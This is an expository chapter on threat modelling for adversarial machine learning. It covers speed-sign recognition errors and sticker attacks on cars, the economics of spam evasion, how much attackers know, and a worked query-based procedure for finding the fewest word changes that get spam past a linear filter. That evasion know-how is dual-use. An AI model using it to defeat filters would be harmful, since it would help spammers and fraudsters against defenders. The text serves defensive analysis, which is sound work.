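Cars also get speed limits wrong when nobody has altered the signs. New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which uses a camera, a map or both to tell the driver the current limit. Some versions also slow the car unless the driver overrides them. To gain approval, a system has to show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test of about 250 miles.

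The British testing organisation Thatcham Research counted errors differently. It checked three cars each time the speed limit changed and ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Hyde (2026) identifies the third car as a Tesla Model Y in *Speed limit warning fail*. The table shows the worst and best results.

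| Car | Correct limit, by distance | Correct limit, by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Accuracy by distance and accuracy by speed limit change differ for much the same reason as success per frame and success per drive. Suppose a 20-mile route has ten speed limit changes, and a car gets two of them wrong for half a mile each. It shows the correct limit for 95% of the distance but only 80% of the changes. The distance measure gives little weight to the changes, where the driver needs the information most.

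All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 and 100 mph. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that such errors can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the system is linked to cruise control. An engineer at Thatcham recommended filtering out limits not used in the country. This would also block some appearing attacks, but not one that imitates a limit used on nearby roads.

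Using a map as well as a camera does not eliminate these errors. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, notes that the hybrid version of the MG ZS uses both. If the car Thatcham tested did too, it still showed the wrong limit after about a quarter of the changes.

These error rates are not directly comparable with attack success rates. Thatcham drove on public roads and counted every wrong limit, whatever the cause, whereas Wang and colleagues used known signs in good light. On the 84 drives where their attacks failed, the car displayed the altered sign correctly, a better record than any car in the British test achieved with ordinary signs. Sunny weather and a speed of 5 mph probably made the task unusually easy.

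A tester can also mistake a car's ordinary errors for the effect of the stickers. If a car misses one unaltered sign in ten, it will miss the sign at least once in three drives 27% of the time, but on all three drives only 0.1% of the time. The two successful combinations are therefore unlikely to be ordinary errors, but a test with mixed results would need many drives past an unaltered sign for comparison.

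An ordinary error and an attack can have the same result for a driver. Ordinary errors are more frequent, but an attacker can choose a dangerous junction and cause the same error in every passing car of a vulnerable model.

### The record on public roads

Searches of news reports, websites and research papers up to early December 2026 found no documented case of someone maliciously altering a sign to fool a car on a public road. The searches did not cover the AI Incident Database, the records of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, or MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, any of which might contain a case. News headlines can make experiments sound like incidents. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) was about Burbano and colleagues' printed commands, which they had not tested on a production car.

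The closest case involved traffic cones rather than an altered sign. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver had stopped dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis. He pulled his car in front of them, put cones around them and threw eggs. The taxis identified the cones correctly and stayed where they were because they are programmed not to enter areas marked by cones. The man needed no knowledge of the model to exploit this. Waymo put the total cost at about $2,000, and the district attorney's office did not press charges because it had found no damage.

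A real sign attack could easily go unrecorded. Stickers look like vandalism, and a driver who sees a wrong limit on the dashboard has little reason to go back and check the sign. With error rates like those in the British test, most people would blame the car.

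## Stating what the attacker wants

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal comes first because it determines what counts as a successful attack and how much effort an attack is worth. Spam filters have plenty of real attackers, but a list of their tricks doesn't show what they want. There is no known case of anyone altering a traffic sign to fool a car, so a designer has no real attackers to study and has to work out who might do it and why.

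### Where the three parts come from

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks on learning systems by three properties, using software that detects intruders in a computer network as its example. "Influence" is whether the attacker alters the training data or only probes the finished model. "Security violation" is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets an intrusion past the detector, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless. "Specificity" is how narrow the attacker's goal is, from getting one particular intrusion through to getting any intrusion through.

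In 2010 the same group's *The security of machine learning* linked these classes of attack to the costs they impose on attacker and defender. A year later Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses a system's responses to infer confidential information.

The three properties did not include the attacker's knowledge. Later work made it a separate part of the threat model, and in 2018 Biggio and Roli reviewed the resulting framework of goal, knowledge and capability. The goal sets the quantity that the attacker tries to maximise, knowledge determines which model the attacker can use to calculate it, and capability sets the allowed changes, written Δ in the worst-case loss.

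The US standards agency NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) to give the field a common vocabulary. The table shows how the terms correspond.

| Question | Barreno and colleagues, Huang and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: which property fails? | Security violation: integrity or availability, plus privacy from 2011 | Security violation: integrity, availability or privacy | The same three, plus misuse for generative AI |
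| Goal: on which inputs? | Specificity: targeted or indiscriminate | Attack specificity: targeted or indiscriminate | No general term, but "targeted poisoning" affects a few chosen inputs |
| Goal: which wrong answer? | No term | Error specificity: specific or generic | Targeted or untargeted evasion |
| Knowledge | Not one of the three properties | Perfect, limited or zero | White-box, grey-box or black-box |
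| Capability: at which stage? | Influence: causative (training) or exploratory (use) | Attack influence: causative or exploratory | Training-time or deployment-time attack |
| Capability: which changes? | Not one of the three properties | Data manipulation constraints | Six capabilities, such as control of training data or query access |

In this table, "targeted" can mean either that the attacker cares about particular inputs, such as one company's mail, or that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "Speed Limit 45". Biggio and Roli warned about the confusion, and NIST's taxonomy uses both meanings. A threat model is clearer if it specifies the inputs and the wrong answer instead of using the word.

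Newer frameworks have more parts. *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes an attacker using seven sets of characteristics, one of which is the attacker's role, such as supplying data or training the model. Cisco (2025) lists 19 attacker objectives. A long list can help a designer notice a forgotten goal, but choosing a category from it doesn't specify which inputs the attacker cares about or how often the attack has to work.

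### Making the goal precise

A precise statement of the attacker's goal specifies the property that fails, the error they want, the inputs the error must affect and how often it must occur.

Most spam attacks break integrity, because the sender wants spam to pass as legitimate mail. But some attackers may want the filter to block legitimate mail, which is an attack on availability. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned the SpamBayes filter in this way by controlling only 1% of its training messages. They also developed a poisoning attack that stops one person from receiving specific emails. Huang and colleagues suggest that a dishonest business owner could use such methods to keep customers' orders from reaching a competitor. A test that counts only missed spam would not detect either attack.

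A spam filter with two labels can misclassify a spam message in only one way, but a sign classifier can give a stop sign dozens of wrong labels, so it matters whether the attacker needs a particular one. The attacker may instead want the model to be unsure. *JevAdvBench* (2026) considers services that act automatically on a model's confident decisions and send the rest to a person. An attacker might want the model to approve a fraudulent claim, or might want to lower its confidence in correct answers to overload the human reviewers.

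The goal "get one message in 10,000 read by a recipient" is more specific than "make the model err", and it can be used to work out how much of the sender's mail a filter has to catch. If people read one in ten of the messages that reach their inboxes, the sender needs to get 10 of every 10,000 past the filter. A filter that catches 99.5% of this sender's mail lets through 50, five times as many as the sender needs. The filter has to catch more than 99.9% to stop the sender from reaching this goal.

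"Make one car pass one stop sign" is a much more demanding goal. The car has to miss the sign throughout its approach, and the driver has to miss it too. The difficulty also depends on whether the attacker wants to affect one particular car or any car. Suppose an altered sign goes undetected by the car on 12% of drives. An attack on one particular car on one evening will probably fail. But if 30 cars of the vulnerable model pass, and each detects or misses the sign independently, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.88³⁰, or about 98%.

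It can help to define the attacker's goal as something the whole vehicle does. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a car's control software as a set of states, such as lane keeping, decelerating and stopped. The attacker wants the car to reach one of them. In the paper's example, the best way to stop the car is to make the camera system detect a minor obstacle. The car then slows down and stops by itself, so the attacker doesn't need a traffic sign.

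### How a goal implies a budget

An attacker who wants money will not knowingly spend more than a success is worth. The goal also affects how many attempts the attacker can make. A bulk mailer can try millions of times, while someone waiting for a particular car may have only one chance.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this reasoning into a game between a spam filter and a spammer. Each tries to maximise its own utility, a number for how good an outcome is, minus its costs:

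Filter: Σ P(x, y) [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

Spammer: Σ P(x, y) [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here x is the original message, y is its true type, and P(x, y) is how often that combination occurs. A(x) is the message after the spammer's changes, and C is the filter's verdict on it. U_C is the value of that verdict to the filter, and U_A is its value to the spammer. V is the filter's cost of examining the message, which is negligible for email, and W is the spammer's cost of making the changes.

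The filter, a naive Bayes model trained on unaltered mail, moves first. The spammer then finds the cheapest set of changes that would get each blocked message through, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. In the experiments, a spam message that got through was worth 20 and each added word cost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. In the earlier worked example, five innocent words brought the odds of spam from 1,000 to 1 to just below even. Adding them would cost 5 and leave a profit of 15. Twenty such words could cancel odds of about a trillion to 1, and the spammer would leave any message with higher odds unchanged.

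In the last move, the filter takes the spammer's strategy into account. For each message that arrives, it works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x for which A(x) = x′

A message with three suspicious words and exactly the five innocent words needed to hide them now looks like disguised spam.

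Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message was counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Spammer's method | Standard filter | Filter that expects the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | Not reported |
| Adding words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
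| Adding words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, every spam message got past the standard filter, while the new filter did as well as if there had been no attack. Under this attack, the new filter also blocked no legitimate messages, compared with two for the standard filter.

These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs and utilities, and on the spammer knowing the filter's model. Dalvi and colleagues considered this unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter by testing it.

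The filter also relies on the spammer behaving optimally. If disguising a message is worthwhile for the spammer, the formula gives the undisguised version a spam probability of zero, because a rational spammer would never send it. Applied literally, the formula would let through obvious spam from someone who didn't bother to disguise it. Dalvi and colleagues recognised that real attackers often act suboptimally and left the problem for later work.

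The game also ran for several rounds, with both sides adapting, and it never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that they became suspicious in the next. The spammer then stopped using them, so they looked innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

Recent game models often leave out the money and effort an attack takes. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treats attacks on image classifiers as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses in accuracy. This attacker has no reason to avoid changes that take a lot of money or effort, so the model can't predict which attacks are worth making.

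### What spam earned in 2008

Dalvi and colleagues chose the value of 20 for their experiments rather than measuring it. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured what a real campaign earned. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites. They counted an attempt to check out as a sale, although the copied shop took no payments.

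| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent in 26 days | 347.6 million |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Sales | 28 |
| Value of sales | $2,731.88 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. Senders usually received 40% to 50% of the value of a sale, which would be at most about $1,370 for this campaign. Hiring someone to send the messages would have cost just under $80 per million, or nearly $28,000 in total. Kanich and colleagues calculated that the campaign would have made a profit only if sending had been 20 times cheaper. They suspected that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves and so did not pay that price.

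The researchers estimated that they had observed about 1.5% of the network. If the rest performed equally well, the whole campaign sent about 23 billion messages in the 26 days and earned the sender about $91,000, at a 50% share. Evasion is worth paying for if:

n × Δd × s > E

Here n is the number of messages sent, Δd is the increase in the share that reach an inbox, s is the sender's average earnings per inbox message, and E is the cost of the evasion. The overall inbox share is unknown, but in the researchers' test accounts it was zero at Hotmail, 0.007% at Gmail and 0.13% behind a Barracuda filter. The table assumes that the share started at 0.01% (10 in 100,000) and that the extra recipients bought as often as the others.

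| Messages reaching an inbox, per 100,000 sent | Sender's earnings in 26 days | Most the sender could pay for the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $91,000 | – |
| 11 | $100,000 | $9,000 |
| 15 | $137,000 | $46,000 |
| 20 | $182,000 | $91,000 |

Getting one more message in 100,000 into an inbox would pay for $9,000 of work. A defender would hardly notice the change, since the filter's catch rate would fall only from 99.990% to 99.989%. A sender who pays the full price for delivery breaks even when about 200 messages in 100,000 reach an inbox, so a filter can catch 99.8% of the spam and still leave the business viable.

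These figures are historical evidence of how the business worked, not estimates for today. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and chance could easily have made the total of 28 sales 20 or 38. The loan offers of 2026, which peaked at 2.37 million flagged messages a day, may have needed far fewer replies per million because a loan can be worth much more than an order of pills.

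The same network can have goals with very different success rates. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards to infect more computers. In one such campaign, the researchers replaced the malicious program with a harmless one, and about one message in 265,000 led someone to run it. Other spammers buy little-traded shares, promote them by email and sell them when the price rises. They don't need to sell a product or even include a link, so a threat model that assumes every spammer must lead the recipient to a shop would leave them out.

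### Attackers who are not after money

A cost model predicts less about people who attack for reasons other than profit. U_A can include the satisfaction of a prank or the value of a publication, but nobody can measure these the way Kanich and colleagues measured sales. Fanshawe College's *Adversary's Model and Attack Scenario*, a 2025 textbook chapter, assumes that attackers make rational decisions to maximise their success. Even if they do, a designer who doesn't know what success is worth to them can't calculate when they would give up.

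NIST's taxonomy separates fraud from demonstrations by researchers. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures in order to claim unemployment benefits. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training their own model and using what they learned from it, but this did not result in real attacks. McAfee's researchers spent 18 months on altered signs with no prospect of selling anything to the drivers, so a threat model based only on profit would have ruled out their work.

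Motives also affect how often an attack has to succeed. Someone who wants publicity can try a hundred times and publish the one video in which the car misreads the sign. A saboteur who wants a crash at a particular junction needs the attack to work when another vehicle is crossing, and may accept costs that no business would. A prankster may be content with any visible mistake and lose interest after an afternoon. The designer can still state these goals precisely, but has to assume a budget, such as one person with a printer and a free weekend, and label it as an assumption.

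This uncertainty makes it harder to decide what protection is worth. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) proposes weighing the cost of a more robust model against the likely rate of attacks and the damage they would do. A mail provider can estimate the rate from its own records. For altered stop signs, the rate may be close to zero but an attack could kill people, so a small change in the assumed rate can reverse the decision.

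### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to copy the attacker's goal from a benchmark. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that research may count a model as vulnerable whenever an altered input changes its classification, and argues for asking whether the attack defeats the purpose of the whole system. A copied goal is easy to recognise when the test counts successes that no attacker would want, such as spam that gets past the filter without its sales pitch.

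Copied goals also lead to misleading comparisons. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, explains that success rates for different objectives measure different risks. In Eykholt and colleagues' test with less exact cropping, for example, the success rate against one classifier was 70% if the attacker wanted a particular label and 90% if any wrong label would do.

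If a goal leaves out how often the attack has to succeed, the people running the test can't decide whether the system passed. Every spam filter in use lets some spam through, so the goal "the attacker gets spam past the filter" is always met. A team with only this goal could report a catch rate of 99.8% without knowing whether that is enough to put the sender out of business.

Some threat models give the attacker's method where they should give the goal, as in "the attacker adds innocent words to spam". Developers can then block that method and declare the threat solved while the same sender reaches the same inboxes with invisible characters. A goal such as "the sender gets enough loan offers read to cover the cost of sending them" would still describe the threat after the sender changed methods.

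## Stating what the attacker knows

A spammer who has a filter's word weights can calculate which words to add. Without them, the spammer has to spend time and money guessing, testing messages or studying a similar filter. The attacker's knowledge therefore affects how slow and expensive an attack is, and researchers disagree about how much knowledge a threat model should assume.

### A checklist of six items

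Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge with four items, θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X is the features (the properties of an input that the model uses), f is the learning algorithm, and w is the parameters. In practice, it also matters which outputs the attacker can see and what they know about the defence, which is any measure intended to stop attacks, such as deleting invisible characters.

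A designer can mark each item as known, guessable or secret. An item is known if the attacker can look it up or buy it, and guessable if they can approximate it well enough to use. It is secret if doing either would take more money or effort than the attacker is willing to spend.

Vendors publish some of this information. Proofpoint, which filters email for companies, describes its detection systems in its *AI Model Card* (2026). The table gives one reasonable set of marks based on that document.

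| Item | What Proofpoint discloses | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Types of data, such as labelled malicious messages | Guessable |
| Features | Types of signal, such as subject lines, links and sender reputation | Guessable |
| Learning algorithm | Nothing | Guessable, since few types of model are in common use |
| Parameters | Nothing | Secret |
| Outputs the attacker can see | Nothing | Unknown until someone tests it |
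| Defence | Retraining on feedback from live use, and review by analysts | Known in outline |

A threat model that calls information "guessable" is more useful if it also gives the probability of a correct guess. Huang and colleagues studied a poisoning attack meant to block one particular email, and in one test they assumed the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word in that email. A tester can repeat such an experiment at 10% and 90% to see how much that probability matters.

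### White, grey and black boxes

Most papers give a single label instead of the list. The table shows what each label means in terms of the six items, following Biggio and Roli for the first four.

| Item | White-box | Grey-box (typical) | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Known | Guessable | Guessable |
| Features | Known | Known | Guessable |
| Learning algorithm | Known | Known | Guessable |
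| Parameters | Known | Secret | Secret |
| Outputs | Known | Varies | Varies |
| Defence | Known | Often unstated | Often unstated |

Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows what task the model performs, and so roughly what data its developers trained it on. For example, someone who wants to fool a car's sign reader knows that the training data included pictures of traffic signs and that the model takes pixels as input.

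Researchers also use the labels inconsistently, as *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found in a review of papers from the main security conferences. Their poster on the work quotes two papers whose attackers know the model's design and settings but not its training data. One paper calls this attacker white-box and the other grey-box. Two more papers describe black-box attackers, but one attacker has ready-made models for the same task and the other doesn't even have a similar dataset.

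A buyer who reads that a filter "resists black-box attacks" can't tell how many queries the testers allowed, if any, or whether the attacker could see the filter's score. The label also doesn't show whether the attacker knew about the defence. An attack designed with that knowledge, called an adaptive attack, can succeed where an ordinary one fails.

### Learning from feedback

In 2002, Graham argued that spammers could not discover the words that mark a person's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work. In the checklist's terms, he treated those words as secret. John Graham-Cumming tested this claim on POPFile, the filter he had developed, and presented the results in 2004.

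In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recalled first trying to get a short spam message past a filter by adding random words, without finding out which versions arrived. Only 0.04% got through. He then gave each message a web bug, a remote image that reports back to the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Whenever a report came back, he used the added words from that message to train a second filter. After 10,000 messages to one user, the second filter had identified a small set of words that could get spam past the first.

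The words that got spam past Graham-Cumming's filter included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, one participant guessed that he had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel. Such words count as signs of legitimate mail in one person's filter but carry no weight in another's, which supports half of Graham's argument.

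The other half, that spammers can't find these words, was wrong for people who write in public. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, also looked at uncommon words published near his email address on the web. About 40% of them were "pure ham", strong signs of legitimate mail. This method was less effective than using feedback, but it required no test messages.

Graham-Cumming considered the 10,000-message attack impractical, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images defeats it. Testing words against a filter is more practical when millions of people share it, because the attacker can open an account behind it and check which messages reach the inbox. Words that work there may also work on everyone else's mail.

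### Learning from queries

Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages, or queries, an attacker with such an account would need. They studied linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters. With xᵢ equal to 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, the filter blocks a message when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

The attacker knows neither the weights w nor the threshold T, but has one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can test others. The attacker wants a delivered message that differs from the ideal sales pitch by as few words as possible. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can always find one that differs by at most twice the minimum number of words, using a number of queries polynomial in n. If the features are continuous quantities instead of words, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest total change for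 any ε above zero, even when changes to some features are weighted more heavily than others.

For words, the attacker starts from the legitimate message and undoes its differences from the sales pitch one at a time, keeping each change if the filter still delivers the message. When no single change works, the attacker tries undoing two differences and making one new change.

A hypothetical filter uses six words. Its weights are 3 for "cheap", 4 for "loan", −6 for "meeting", −3 for "agenda", −2 for "thanks" and −1 for "Monday", and it blocks messages that score above 2. The ideal spam is "cheap loan", which scores 7. The attacker's legitimate message is "agenda thanks Monday".

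| Query | Message tested | Score (hidden from the attacker) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap, agenda, thanks, Monday | −3 | Delivered, so keep "cheap" |
| 2 | cheap, loan, agenda, thanks, Monday | 1 | Delivered, so keep "loan" |
| 3 | cheap, loan, thanks, Monday | 4 | Blocked, so restore "agenda" |
| 4 | cheap, loan, agenda, Monday | 3 | Blocked, so restore "thanks" |
| 5 | cheap, loan, agenda, thanks | 2 | Delivered, so drop "Monday" |
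| 6 | loan | 4 | Blocked |
| 7 | cheap | 3 | Blocked |
| 8 | cheap, loan, Monday | 6 | Blocked |
| 9 | cheap, loan, meeting | 1 | Delivered |
| 10 | cheap, loan | 7 | Blocked, so stop |

After five queries, the attacker has a working disguise with two added words. In queries 6 to 9, the attacker tries to replace both with a single change, and "meeting" works. The tenth query confirms that this word is necessary, so the attacker has found the disguise with the fewest changes among 64 possible messages.

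The procedure can stop before reaching the minimum number of changes, but it never ends with more than twice that number. Suppose a delivered message existed with fewer than half as many changes as the current one. Its most helpful change would help more than the two least helpful current changes combined. The procedure tries replacing every pair of changes with a single change, so it would have found that improvement and continued.

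A round of this takes at most about k + ½k²n queries for n words and k changes. For 1,000 words and 30 changes, that is about 450,000 queries, which is a lot of emails but far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages. Lowd and Meek also proved that deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision is, in general, computationally intractable (NP-complete). An attacker can therefore find an evasion that needs few changes without reconstructing the filter, even if its parameters are kept secret.

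They then ran a faster version of the procedure on filters trained on Hotmail messages, 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

| Words the attacker could try | Median queries, naive Bayes | Median queries, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| The 1,000 most common English words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random English words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

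More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and none needed over 50% more. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek thought that a real attacker could usually avoid this problem by starting from different messages.

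The theorem assumes that the filter stays the same and answers every query consistently, but production systems may do neither. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works for Facebook's parent company Meta, describe Facebook's spam defences as four layers that examine automation, account access, behaviour and finally content. The automation layer blocks rapid series of queries before they reach the content models. Blocked senders usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and may get different responses to the same post. An attacker could still learn something from such a system, but not with the procedure in the table.

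### Learning from a copy

An attacker who can't send many queries can train a surrogate model on similar data, design an attack against it and use the attack on the target. This transfer attack can work because both models learn from the same regularities. "Meeting" is more common in legitimate mail than in spam whichever company trains the filter, so two filters will probably both give it a negative weight.

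For linear models, a short calculation shows how much of the attack carries over. Let w be the target's weights, ŵ the surrogate's, and θ the angle between these two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. The attacker makes a change δ of size ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest. The target's score then changes by

w·δ = −ε‖w‖ cos θ

With the real weights, the attacker could have lowered the score by ε‖w‖. If cos θ is 0.6, the transfer attack has 60% of that effect, and the attacker can make up the difference with a change two-thirds larger. If cos θ is 0, the attack has no effect. The same reasoning holds approximately for small changes to the input of a neural network, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient lists how quickly the output changes as each input value changes, and someone with the model's parameters can calculate it directly.

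Transfer fails when the attack relies on peculiarities of the surrogate, or when the target has components that the surrogate lacks. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations on commercial cars, and only 2 worked.

A surrogate becomes much more accurate if the attacker can train it on the target's own outputs. In 2019, the security researchers Pearce and Landers did this to Proofpoint's spam filter, which wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. Their code, published as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), used collections of scored emails and a "copy-cat model" to attack the scoring system. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could use insights from the copy to write emails that got better scores.

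Outsiders could see the scores because of how some customers had set up their mail. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the customer's server, which sat behind Proofpoint's filter, could return the message with the scores still in its headers. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses earlier and gave them the option of removing the header.

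Proofpoint rated the problem low in severity. It said the copied score was intermediate and did not directly decide what the filter blocked. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used an engine that adapted to each recipient. These are good reasons to doubt that the copy could predict every verdict. But an intermediate score can still show which words look suspicious, and Proofpoint gave no measurement of how quickly the copy went out of date.

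An attacker can learn much more from numerical scores than from verdicts. If the six-word filter revealed its scores, an attacker could send an empty message and six messages of one word each, then subtract the empty message's score from each of the others. Those seven queries would give every weight exactly, and the attacker could then work out the smallest change that would disguise any message, without further queries. The ten queries in the table gave a disguise for only one message.

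### How much knowledge to assume

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system apart from the key. Many researchers apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning by testing a model against attackers who know everything about the model. Graham similarly asked how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how a filter worked.

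There is good evidence that secrets leak. Graham-Cumming found words that Graham thought nobody could find, and strangers obtained Proofpoint's scores through returned mail. A white-box test also covers attackers nobody has thought of yet, because it estimates the most damage any attacker with the same capabilities could do. And a model has no real equivalent of a cipher key, which can be replaced with an unrelated one in minutes if it is lost. A developer who retrains a model on similar data will probably get similar parameters, and old attacks may transfer to the new version.

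Apruzzese and colleagues object that this directs effort towards attackers who may not exist. They obtained data from a company whose image-based models detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated or belonged to 40 frequently targeted brands. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had blurred logos (23 pages), cropped images (20) or changed how the company's name looked (25), and some had left the name out. Attackers have used such tricks for decades, and can use them without computing a model's gradients.

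Other evidence supports this. A search of more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of cybercrime was building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not optimising an adversarial example. Of 88 research papers on attacks and defences from 2019 to 2021, 63% tested images and only 5% malware, phishing or network intrusion.

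The phishing study could have missed successful gradient-based attacks. The researchers examined only pages on which the detector was uncertain, but a successful attack could make it confident that a page was harmless, which would keep that page out of the sample. They accepted that they could not rule out the use of gradients. In their conference slides, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

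*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in a network's traffic. It points out that outsiders have no access to a deployed detector's gradients and that its designers never meant them to query it. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could run a similar but slower search for the same weakness by trying random changes and keeping the best.

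A 2021 contest shows how hard it is to measure how much missing knowledge hinders an attacker. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors, whose workings they could not see, gave each page a low score. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two experts from the security company Kaspersky, finished on day 42, while the person who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts don't measure the time and expertise an attack takes. Elapsed time is also a rough measure, since the winners deliberately waited to see how others did.

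How much knowledge to assume the attacker has depends on the decision being made. A carmaker choosing a sign reader that will stay in cars for ten years should test against a white-box attacker, because it can't rely on a secret lasting that long or on being able to replace the hardware. The same goes for any model that customers can download. A mail provider deciding what its analysts should work on this month will learn more from the tricks in current mail than from a white-box test. A filter that fails such a test may still stop nearly all of today's spam, though it may stop working as soon as a sender gets a copy of it.

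Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. But they warn against inventing an attacker who knows almost nothing and yet uses a very sophisticated method, when a simpler one would achieve the same goal.

### Recording the entries and checking them

A query limit is useful only if it limits the attacker, not just each account. If an attack needs q queries and the attacker has m accounts, each limited to r queries a day, the attack takes q / (r × m) days. At 100 messages a day per account, the 9,000 queries in Lowd and Meek's easiest case take 90 days with one account but less than two days with 50. The entry should therefore include what another account costs.

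A designer also has to compare this figure with how often the system changes. If weekly retraining makes earlier answers useless, the attacker with 50 accounts finishes but the one with a single account never does. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of today's filter would help tomorrow, so the designer shouldn't assume that every update resets the attacker's progress. For example, a system may get new rules every five minutes while the main model's weights stay the same.

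The table shows how a mail provider might write these entries and find out that one is wrong. The numbers are invented.

| Entry | Example | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query limit | 100 test messages per account per day, and a new account costs $1 | Many accounts receive nearly identical messages that differ by a word or two |
| Visible outputs | Delivered or blocked, with no score | A message returned to an outside account contains a score |
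| Update frequency | Rules hourly, model weekly | An evasion found before an update still works after it |
| Parameters | Secret | Attacks built on a surrogate trained on public mail often get through |

The provider can look for most of these signs itself. It can check the visible outputs by writing to real and invented addresses from an outside account and reading everything that comes back, including error messages and headers. It can check the update frequency by keeping a set of old evasions and sending them again after each update.

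A carmaker can't count queries in the same way, because anyone who buys or rents the car can test it in private. The dashboard shows which sign the car has detected, though it gives no score. An older car may never get an update that changes the result. A manufacturer might also have marked its cars' memory for signs as secret, but Wang and colleagues discovered it without access to the cars' software.

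## Stating what the attacker can do

A statement of capabilities covers which inputs or training data the attacker can reach, how far they can change them, how many tries they get, and how much money or effort each try takes. These facts determine Δ, the set of changes that the worst-case loss allows. Many papers replace them with a single number, a limit on how much each pixel of an image may change. That limit doesn't fit a spammer, who can rewrite a whole message, or someone putting a sticker on a traffic sign, who can't edit the image's pixels directly.

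### The usual limit on pixel changes

An image file stores each pixel's colour as numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually measure the size of the attacker's change to those numbers, δ, with an Lp norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

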